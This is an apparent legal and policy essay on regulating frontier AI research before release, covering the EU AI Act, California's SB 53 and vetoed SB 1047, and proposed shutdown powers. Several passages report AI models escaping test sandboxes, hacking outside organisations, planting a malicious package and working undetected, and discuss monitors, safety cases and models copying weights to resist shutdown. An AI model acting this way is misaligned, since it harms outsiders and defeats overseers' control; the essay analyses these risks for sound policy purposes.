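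The arguments about own use, deployers and output bring AI systems under the Act, but many of its strictest duties on systems apply only to high-risk uses. Using an agent to write training code probably isn't one. For frontier research, the duties on general-purpose models matter more, but under Article 2 they apply only when a provider places a model on the market.

Pistillo relies on recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles. Under that recital, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts the system into service. Laboratories usually have to build a model into a system before it is useful, because a model without tools can do little, so few internally deployed models would fall outside this rule. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker,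 specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

There are good arguments against this view. Article 2 mentions putting systems into service but not models, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under an exception in Recital 97, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote, the duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and nobody's rights are affected. Anyone who relies on the recital to bring internal models into the Act has to accept this exception too.

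Recitals can help courts interpret a law, but they cannot override its articles. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a reading of recital 109 that would widen the scientific exemption. His own use of recital 97 is easier to defend, because that recital explains a term in the Act without contradicting an article. Still, his case is much stronger for internal systems than for the models inside them. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

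### Scientific and product-oriented research

If the Act does cover internal deployment, developers' duties will depend partly on how far the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) protects them. The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system or model is on the market or in service.

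Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes developing a product and scaling up its manufacture. He takes two tests from this distinction, the scale of the work and its purpose.

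One of his examples of scientific work is building a "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a fault, such as hidden deception, so they can study it. Another is interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. OpenAI, for instance, trained small models similar to the outdated GPT-2 with most of their internal connections set to zero, which made their workings easier to follow. He classes work on using graphics processors more efficiently, and on training methods that repair weaknesses in current systems, as product work.

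Pistillo acknowledges that the tests of scale and purpose both have problems. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, but its purpose is plainly scientific. The EU's data protection law counts applied and privately funded work as scientific research and does not mention scale. Purpose is hard to judge because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in the next commercial model.

Purpose still seems the better test, since Article 2(6) refers to a "sole purpose". But purpose has little to do with danger. A very capable model that researchers trained to deceive people could be exempt because they built it only for science, while a harmless office assistant is not. The chemical rules partly avoid this problem by requiring controlled conditions, but Article 2(6) has no such requirement.

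### Duties that cover a model's whole life

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, including risks that arise during development, before release. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. If the same developer later fine-tunes the model, it is still the same model for this purpose, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

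A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or expecting to reach them. The developer in the 100-day example knows from its own plan that it will pass this level, so the notice could be due before the run starts.

The Code of Practice turns the lifecycle duty into more specific commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to continue development or not depending on whether the risks are acceptable. They also agree to maintain safeguards and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and to report serious incidents at any stage. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download. The full risk report is due only before the model goes on the market, so officials may learn the details after most of the research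 is over. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* explains that the chapter concerns only a small number of companies.

These commitments seem to conflict with Article 2(8), which excludes research before release. One way to reconcile them is to say that release makes the earlier work reviewable. Suppose a developer trains a model in February and sells it in the EU in July. From July, the Commission could ask how the developer managed risks in February. If the developer never sold the model or put it to use, the duty might never apply. A company that plans to release a model therefore has good reason to follow the rules from the start, while one that plans to keep it private has much less reason to do so.

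The attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, the lifecycle duties arguably extended to further tests of it. Whether those duties applied to the research model probably depends on whether internal use triggers them.

### Internal use in the American state laws

The state laws are clearer about internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The frameworks must also explain how developers review the risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

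New York and Illinois also require frameworks and regular summaries to cover internal use. Their registration rules apply earlier, because a large developer must register before it develops a frontier model in the state.

In all three states, a developer must publish a report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model (Mondaq, 2026), so a model that never leaves the company doesn't need one. The state, but not the public, would receive a summary of the risks from using such a model.

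The internal-use duty also depends on revenue. Suppose a company raised $5 billion from investors, trained a frontier model and used it only for its own research. If neither it nor its affiliates sold anything, it would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so the clause on internal use would not apply. This is a serious gap, since a company with nothing to sell may be the most likely to keep its model private.

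Companies may also read the clause narrowly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies the company's risk process to models deployed externally and, for risks that come from circumventing oversight, "in some cases internally." Under California's law, such circumvention is only one example of the risks from internal use. An unreleased agent could also damage an outsider's systems while its supervisors watched without understanding what it was doing.

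### SB 1047 and its veto

California came close to adopting a much earlier trigger. In 2024 the legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modified versions.

The bill used a compute threshold to define which models it covered. Before starting to train a covered model, the developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly. Before releasing the model, or using it even internally for anything other than training or reasonable evaluation, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The release or use would have been illegal if the risk of critical harm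 was unreasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security while "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", as quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model would be used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and would have applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems can do and could adapt as the technology changed. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

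The objection to size is hard to reconcile with Newsom's decision a year later to sign SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. However, SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so including a harmless model by mistake is much less burdensome. The objection about how people use a model bears more directly on the trigger. If most of the danger comes from use, there is little reason to impose duties before training. This reasoning works well for a model that gives bad medical advice but poorly for one that escapes during a test, a type of accident that had received much less attention in 2024.

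Newsom returned to some of the bill's ideas in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. CalMatters reported that he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators and a "kill switch", and to make companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model. Wiener welcomed the order.

### Four research projects under these laws

Four hypothetical projects show how the choice of trigger affects when legal duties begin. A university trains a small language model with 10²² operations for a single study. A large frontier developer starts a training run for a model that it plans to sell. The same developer keeps another model private and uses it to build a successor. The developer also tests an unreleased model's hacking skills on computers connected to the internet.

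| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University's small model | Exempt | No duties | No duties |
| Frontier training run | Risk management from the start of pre-training, if the model later reaches the EU market | Developer must follow its own framework; registration in New York and Illinois | Security, safety protocol and shutdown ability before training |
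| Never-released model used to build its successor | Disputed | Framework and regular summaries must cover internal use | Risk assessment before that use; illegal if the risk is unreasonable |
| Pre-release test connected to the internet | Mostly excluded, unless lifecycle duties apply | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Pre-training safeguards still apply, but no new assessment for a reasonable evaluation |

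None of the texts imposes duties on the university. Its model was trained with far fewer than 10²³ operations, the level at which the Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose. The Commission had first proposed a lower figure, but raised it because the smaller models among its examples were research models from academic and other non-commercial groups, and it thought the Act should not cover such models. Publishing the model might end the exemption for science, since a public release rarely has only a scientific purpose, but the model would still be too small for the duties on general-purpose models. The university would have to reassess its duties if it turned the model into a high-risk product, such as software for screening job applicants.

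For the frontier training run, the state laws affect the developer's paperwork more than the run, which no state official has to approve.

A model that is never released is the hardest case in Europe. If the developer runs it in California and nobody in the Union uses it or its output, the Act probably does not apply. If engineers in Paris use it, Pistillo's arguments become relevant. The exemption for science is unlikely to help, because building the next commercial model is product-oriented. The developer would have a better defence under the exception in recital 97, where it could argue that the internal model only speeds up the work and is not essential to any product. That argument would become less convincing as the model did more of the work.

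The internet test probably does not count as testing in real-world conditions, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and the test measures how well a model can hack with its safeguards off. It is still more likely to qualify than ExploitGym, which was meant to be isolated, because the developer deliberately connects it to the internet. Even if it did qualify, the Act's detailed rules on real-world tests are for high-risk systems. The lifecycle duties are therefore more likely to matter, if the developer later puts the model on the EU market.

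SB 1047 would also have left room for dispute here. It would have required developers to assess a model before using it, but exempted use for "reasonable" evaluation. A developer would have called its test reasonable, and the attorney general could have replied that testing hacking skills with internet access and no monitoring was unreasonable.

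## The argument for regulating research itself

A frontier developer that tests an unreleased model's hacking skills has few specific legal duties beyond the promises in its own safety framework. The argument for changing this has three premises:

1. AI work can do serious harm before release.
2. A check at release comes too late to prevent some of that harm.
3. Developers' own choices and the existing backstops do not reduce it enough.

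If the first premise is false, there is nothing to prevent. If the second is false, a release check would be enough and the law would not need to regulate research. If the third is false, a new law would add costs for little gain. Together, the premises support some binding duty before release, but only for work that meets all three, which excludes a university's small language model. They also do not show that any particular rule would work or survive a constitutional challenge.

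### Harm before release

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a test can harm an outsider, and it was not the only case in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the evaluations went back to April. Mythos 5 placed a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

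California officials have described a wider pattern. The governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom wrote that some agents had worked "undetected for months" to hack other companies. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing. The two totals can't be added together because they probably overlap and the lawsuit's includes incidents that never affected an outsider.

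Two companies with separate staff and systems had similar accidents within a few months, so bad luck at one laboratory is a poor explanation. But much of the evidence comes from the developers. A laboratory that has reported no escapes may have better isolation, or it may not have looked for escapes.

Reported losses have been limited so far, and no incident came close to the harm in California's definition of catastrophic risk. An opponent of regulating research could say that these were ordinary computer break-ins, the kind companies suffer all the time and usually recover from.

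A lack of disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each escape has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the escapes are independent, the probability of seeing no catastrophe in *n* escapes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 80 escapes, that probability is still 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. The record is therefore compatible with anything from no risk to about one catastrophe per 27 escapes. The calculation also assumes that future escapes will resemble past ones, although later models will probably be more capable.

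The amount of damage also depended partly on luck. The malicious package ran on 15 systems, but once it was public, that number depended on who downloaded it rather than on Anthropic's precautions.

The first premise is therefore well supported for harm like the Hugging Face break-in, which was serious for the company involved. It is plausible but unproven for catastrophic harm. This difference matters for the third premise because a frontier developer can pay for the damage from a break-in but not for a catastrophe.

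### What a release check would miss

A release check works best when the danger comes from how customers use a model. An examiner tests the finished model, and if people could use it to build a weapon, the developer has to fix it or keep it off the market. This check would not have helped the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, because the harm came from the testing. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack would never have reached an examiner, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

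A release check could make this danger worse. The examiner will want to know what a model can do with its safeguards off, so the developer will have to run more of the tests that went wrong in 2026. A law that requires dangerous tests therefore needs a rule on how to isolate them.

Thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as training produces them, then run the model without the developer's monitoring. If a regulator blocked a model's release because it was too dangerous, the weights would still be on the company's servers, where thieves could copy them. Good security therefore has to be in place before training produces a model worth stealing.

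Anthropic seems to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said the delay was meant to secure the new model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. None of the test incidents above was a theft of weights, so this part of the argument relies more on reasoning than on recent experience.

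### Models that help to build their successors

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. AI researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. In the full version, a model would build its successor without any human involvement. Amodei called this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thought current AI could not do it yet but might be able to in the near future.

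AI laboratories already automate part of their research by having models write code for the people who train the next model. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its systems. This figure is weak evidence of how much faster research has become, because the remaining code may be the hardest part, and research also involves choosing experiments and waiting for results.

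In a report that Anthropic commissioned, METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI development. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. With "substantial uncertainty", it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. On a simple reading, the pace doubled with that help and would have risen by only 20% without it, so AI made progress about two-thirds faster.

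Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors. Salvaggio is sceptical of the idea of an intelligence explosion and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to welcome a report of rapid progress. But the estimate is better evidence than the share of code, and it describes work that happens almost entirely before release.

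Suppose a developer finishes one model in January, uses it to build a second by April, and uses the second to build a third by June. If the developer releases only the third, an examiner who checks released models in July never sees the first two. If the first model had a hidden fault that made it write subtly unsafe training code, the fault could have affected both successors. The examiner might find it in the third model, but by then the developer could be using that model to build a fourth.

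As a remedy, Amodei proposes a waiting period so that people can study a new model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic now imposes a 14-day wait on any newly trained model that advances the frontier, though the model may work on safety research during that time. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait.

A waiting period has a larger effect when research is faster. The table uses an invented example in which each model does all the work of building its successor and nothing else causes delay.

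| Time to build a successor | Generations a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24.3 | 4.0 |

With a 90-day wait, a laboratory could complete at most about four generations a year, however fast its models became. With Anthropic's 14 days, the limit would be about 26. The real effect would be smaller, because older models that had already finished their wait could keep working on the next model.

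Nobody knows how soon this will matter. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. It also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one-third if development continued on its current path. These are personal judgments about something that has never happened, but a legislator does not have to accept them to see that a release check would miss the danger if it arose.

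### Losing control before release

A loss of control is irreversible when people can no longer stop or correct a model. OpenAI could respond to the July attack by shutting down its own workloads. That would not stop a model that had copied its weights to other computers, because the copies could keep running after the developer switched off the original.

If a model copied itself out of the laboratory during training or testing, a release check would come too late, and even an emergency shutdown order might fail. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a newspaper article on California's proposals, the state's own report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The precautions that matter here are isolation during training and testing, and monitors that raise an alert before a model copies itself.

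A good reply to all of this is that release exposes far more people to the model. A laboratory has fewer staff than customers, and it can watch what its staff do. After release, millions of people may use the model, including criminals the laboratory would never hire. If a regulator has only a few experts, it might prevent more harm by having them examine products rather than research.

Suppose that a model would cause $100 million in expected harm before release and $900 million after it. A release check that halved the harm after release would save $450 million, while a rule about research could save at most $100 million. But a research rule that cost $20 million and halved the harm before release would still bring a net gain of $30 million. The greater harm after release is a reason to check models at release and to spend more effort there, but it does not show that the check would be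 enough.

The comparison also assumes that harm grows with the number of users. This is true of fraud and bad medical advice, but less true of an agent that escapes, because one careless test may be enough to cause the harm. The second premise is strongest for harms of this kind, and it is fairly easy to defend because it requires only that a release check would miss some of them.

### Developers' own restraint

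The third premise is harder to assess, because the leading developers have taken several safety measures that no law required. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models in the summer of 2026, restricted its work on Astra, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed its next training run and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. thezvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company.

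These steps take money and time. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. A company that cared only about winning would not accept such a delay, so some developers act responsibly even when the law does not force them to.

OpenAI went further in its recommendations in September 2026, when it called for mandatory safety cases before any further frontier reinforcement learning run. It thereby accepted much of the first two premises, because a safety case before training is useful only if training can be dangerous and a later document would come too late.

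In a simple safety case for a training run, the developer might argue that agents are unlikely to leave the sandbox and that monitors would catch them if they did. If the developer has evidence that agents escape in one run out of 100 and that the monitors miss one escape in ten, an escape would go unnoticed in one run out of 1,000. This figure assumes that the two failures are independent, and a good reviewer would ask whether they are. If the same fault let agents out and hid them from the monitors, the figure could be as high as one in 100. The safety case is useful because the developer has to state this assumption before the run, when someone can still object.

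OpenAI's recommendation gives outsiders no power to object. Until a law requires safety cases, the company decides what evidence is good enough, who reviews it and whether a weak case stops the run, and it can abandon the practice. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, then chose to delay a training run nine months later. The delay shows that a company can be careful without a pledge, but outsiders can't count on that when the company can drop its commitments.

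Restraint is also hardest when rivals continue. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reported. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but around the start of December thezvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. OpenAI may have fixed the earlier model's problems by then, but the public has to rely on the company's account because no outside authority had to approve the change.

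Company leaders also decide how far restraint should go. Hashim and colleagues quote a New York Times essay in which Jasmine Sun wrote that some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models, even if its competitors continued. Amodei rejected the idea and said the company could pace itself without harming its position. He may have been right, since a laboratory that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. But if laboratories reason this way, each one's caution depends on how close its rivals are.

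The existing backstops do not make up for this. State penalties are small compared with the cost of a long pause, and a developer cannot pay more in damages than it owns. A court in one of the pending lawsuits might order OpenAI to use better monitors, but the order would bind only OpenAI.

For break-ins like those in the summer, the third premise is open to dispute. Developers improved their monitoring within weeks, can afford the damages, and would lose customers as well as money if there were more accidents. It might be reasonable to wait and see whether this is enough. Waiting is a poor test when the risk is a catastrophe, because the failure of voluntary restraint would become clear only once the catastrophe had happened.

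### California's report on AI safety

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report Newsom ordered in September, came out in November 2026 and proposed regulating frontier development well before models are released. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and the governor's panel of four experts.

The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency that large frontier developers would have to meet during training, development and deployment. This would address the second premise because the standards would apply before release, and the third because the state would set rules that companies currently write for themselves.

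Independent verifiers licensed by the state would turn the standards into tests and check developers continuously. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their findings without redactions. The rule against redactions would apply only to verifiers' work under the law, so a company could still withhold evidence from a study it commissioned for its own purposes, such as METR's study of Anthropic. If METR had made the same estimate as a licensed verifier, the state could have seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

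According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the developer would have to prove that it was complying. If it could not, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of further development. This would give safety cases the legal force they lack in OpenAI's proposal. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, strongly supports the plan and wants readers to campaign for it.

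Developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and Al Bayan gives a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. These reports would help to test the first premise by showing how common and harmful escapes are, and the state would no longer have to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

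The report also proposes letting state officials order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency, if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

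Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the government to persuade a judge before stopping a model, whereas in California the model would stop first and the judge would review the order afterwards. Stopping first is safer if the danger is real but does more harm if officials are mistaken. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, raised a related objection to Amodei's plan, saying it would align AI but not the officials in charge of the switch.

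The developer would still be responsible for acting first, and the state would step in if the developer could not or would not act. Each company would work with its cloud providers on a shutdown plan that included halting training and disabling agents. Independent evaluators would check that the plan worked even if the model resisted, copied its weights elsewhere or let outsiders reach the shutdown controls. The state's power would therefore cover research, which addresses the second premise, and would not depend on the company's consent, which addresses the third. But someone would have to recognise the emergency before the state could step in. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, its own responders did not know how many agents were communicating, and a state official would have known less.

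The most unusual proposal would require companies to report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share that went to AI doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. This addresses the part of the second premise about successors, because a cap would make the developer slow down before it had a product to release.

A cap on the share of chips that a developer can use for AI-run research does not limit the total number it uses. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 for AI-run research. A 25% cap would cut this to 25,000. If the developer later bought another 100,000 chips, the same cap would allow 50,000, more than it used before the cap. The state would have to lower the percentage as companies grew or cap the total instead. Wiblin also warns that the law must define AI research so that companies cannot avoid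 the cap by relabelling their work.

| Proposal | Current California law | Premise it answers |
|---|---|---|
| State standards at every stage | Large developers write their own frameworks | Second and third |
| Licensed independent verifiers | Frontier developers do not need an audit | Third |
| Reports of any loss of control, usually within 48 hours | 15 days, with a narrower definition | First, by providing evidence |
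| Emergency shutdown | No such power | Second and third |
| Compute reports and a cap on AI-run research | No such duty or power | Second |

### Whether the proposals will become law

None of these recommendations was law at the start of December 2026. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with it from January. He pledged to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", CalMatters reported. Wiblin noted that Becerra also named standards and independent verification but did not mention the cap on AI-run research.

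The date a law takes effect may matter as much as its content. A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, according to Wiblin. An urgency measure takes effect on the day the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, so they could pass an urgency measure, though a few members could demand a weaker bill in return for their votes.

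Some preparation does not need new legislation. Newsom's order moved the deadline for setting criteria for independent verifiers from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The state could therefore start recognising qualified verifiers before it has any power to require developers to use them.

Members of Congress have taken up the same concerns. In November, Representative Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum for AI law and add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Three other representatives announced another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The research group IFP has proposed the milder step of having CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, write guidelines on managing rapid gains in capability. Hashim and colleagues thought that federal legislation was unlikely to pass within a few months and that the states were the best hope for quick action.

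A California law that takes effect in January 2028 would come too late for the first models that can build their successors if the earliest forecasts are right. If they are wrong, the state would have time to test shutdown plans and train verifiers before relying on them. Incident reporting is useful either way, and it requires much less certainty about the future than a cap on research does.

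## Whether research can be regulated well

Most technologies reach the market before anyone regulates them. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) named nuclear technology and human cloning as rare cases in which societies restricted development in advance. Even if some AI research is dangerous enough to be another exception, a rule restricting it still has to work in practice and prevent more harm than it causes.

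Two sample rules make the objections to such regulation easier to judge. An isolation rule would apply when a frontier developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities with some of the model's safeguards off. The developer would have to cut the test off from the internet and from its other systems, run automated monitors, and have someone on call who could stop the test. An approval rule would require a developer to get an authority's permission before starting a training run above a set amount of computing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required safeguards before training but not permission.

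### What regulators know about experiments

An official who has never trained a frontier model may have to decide whether an experiment is safe when even the people running it don't know. Legislators can also require the impossible. A draft of the EU AI Act required the data behind high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Kretschmer and colleagues criticised this, pointing out that nobody can tell whether a dataset is free of errors without a good idea of the truth it is meant to record. The final Act requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible".

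They also doubted that human oversight would work, because people cannot check everything an AI system does and a sample may miss rare events. Suppose agents exchange 70,000 messages, ten of which reveal a plan to attack another company, and a reviewer reads 1% of the messages at random. The reviewer has a 90% chance of seeing none of the ten. A rule that only required a person to look over the agents' messages would therefore achieve little.

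However, a regulator can require precautions that help whatever the experiment is about, such as monitors that read every message, and inspectors can check for these without understanding the model. When the regulator does have to judge the experiment itself, it can require a safety case and hire outside experts to examine it.

This reply is more convincing for rules that require isolation than for rules that require approval. Suppose developers seek approval for 20 large training runs a year, one of which would be dangerous, and officials stop 70% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. In an average year they stop 0.7 dangerous runs and 1.9 safe ones. If each mistaken stop costs $100 million, the rule is worth having only if stopping a dangerous run prevents more than about $270 million of harm. If the officials do no better than chance and stop 10% of both kinds, stopping a dangerous run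 would have to prevent more than $1.9 billion of harm.

A catastrophe would cost far more than either amount, but whether officials, good or poor, are worthwhile also depends on how common dangerous runs are. Nobody knows that proportion. If only one run in 1,000 is dangerous, the more skilled officials have to prevent about $14 billion of harm each time they stop one to be worthwhile.

### Defining and observing research

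It is hard to define what counts as research. An engineer who fixes a bug, changes how a model earns rewards and then lets it work overnight may have done maintenance, an experiment or both. Developers could therefore relabel their work to avoid a rule on research, as they could with California's proposed cap on AI-run research. A rule that required isolation only for tests of dangerous capabilities would have applied to ExploitGym, but not to the training runs in which OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May 2026.

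A better definition would describe the conditions of the work and ignore its purpose. The rule could apply whenever a frontier model can run programs and lacks the safeguards it would have in a product. Engineers usually record these facts when they set up a run, so an auditor can check them afterwards.

Large training runs are fairly easy to observe because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks and use a lot of electricity. Testing a finished model takes much less computing, so a developer could hide a dangerous test among its ordinary work. The regulator would have to rely on logs, employees who report violations, and penalties large enough to deter concealment. This is a weakness of the isolation rule, though a company with hundreds of staff would find it hard to keep such tests secret for long.

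### The burden on safety research and small groups

Safety researchers often produce dangerous behaviour on purpose, for instance by training a model to deceive people. A law that made this slow or expensive could delay the work that makes other experiments safer.

Compliance is also harder for small groups to afford. If following a rule costs $200,000, that is 40% of a $500,000 research grant but only 0.02% of the budget for a $1 billion training run. A large developer might welcome the rule because it would discourage competitors.

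It makes more sense to exempt research according to the danger it poses than to exempt all safety research, because ExploitGym was a safety evaluation. A university group deceiving a small model would then have no new duties. Independent researchers who need an unprotected frontier model could use a secure test facility run by the developer or the government, just as small biology groups share high-containment laboratories. The developer should not be able to turn away critics, or the rule would let it control who may find its faults.

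### Work that moves abroad or into secrecy

A strict rule can make the world less safe if it drives research to places with weaker protections. Suppose a rule cuts the risk from the work that stays by 60%, while the work that leaves becomes twice as dangerous. If *m* is the share that leaves, the total risk compared with the risk before the rule is

0.4 × (1 − *m*) + 2*m*.

Total risk falls to 72% of its former level if 20% of the work leaves, but rises to 104% if 40% leaves. The rule increases total risk once more than 37.5% of the work has left.

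An isolation rule is unlikely to drive developers abroad, because a developer would have to move its staff and computers to save only the cost of some monitors and network controls. A long wait for approval is a stronger reason to leave, especially if rivals elsewhere don't have to wait. Even then, frontier training needs large data centres that take years to build, and a government can require developers to show that they followed its rules before they sell to its citizens. Moving a test from California to Texas is much easier than moving it abroad, which is a good reason to prefer a federal rule to state rules.

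A developer can also stay where it is and tell outsiders less. Hatz reviews what historians of nuclear technology have learned about secrecy. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep early fission research quiet, with limited or ambiguous success at best, and Soviet spies later obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Toby Ord, one of the researchers Hatz discusses, concluded that rivals would stay close behind even an AI project guarded as heavily as Los Alamos. Others argued that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust needed for cooperation.

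If that is right, research done in secret loses outside scrutiny but still reaches rivals before long. A regulator can reduce the temptation to hide research by keeping trade secrets confidential and by punishing concealment more heavily than an honestly reported accident. It can't remove the temptation, because a developer that reports nothing also avoids questions.

### Free inquiry and protected speech

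Scientists have good reasons to distrust officials who decide which questions people may ask. An authority may suppress a finding because it is embarrassing, and nobody can know in advance which research will be useful. In the United States, the First Amendment also protects speech from the government.

Limits on publishing should be considered separately from limits on conduct. A law against describing how AI agents escape from a sandbox would restrict speech, while a law requiring a developer to isolate its agents would restrict what the developer does with them but leave its staff free to publish what they learned.

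Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s and wanted to publish its source code. The government treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed an export licence to put the code on the internet, where foreigners could read it. He sued in 1995, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States*.

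The majority held that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas to one another, which made the licence a prior restraint, meaning a government veto on speech before anyone hears it. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, the whole process had no firm time limit, and a refused applicant could not go to court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something.

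*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a new ruling on the main question. Other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be protected speech. But one of them, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

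Courts would probably uphold an isolation rule. The Supreme Court has not recognised a right to run experiments. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may restrict conduct that also expresses something if it has an important reason unrelated to the message, such as protecting strangers' computers, and restricts no more speech than necessary.

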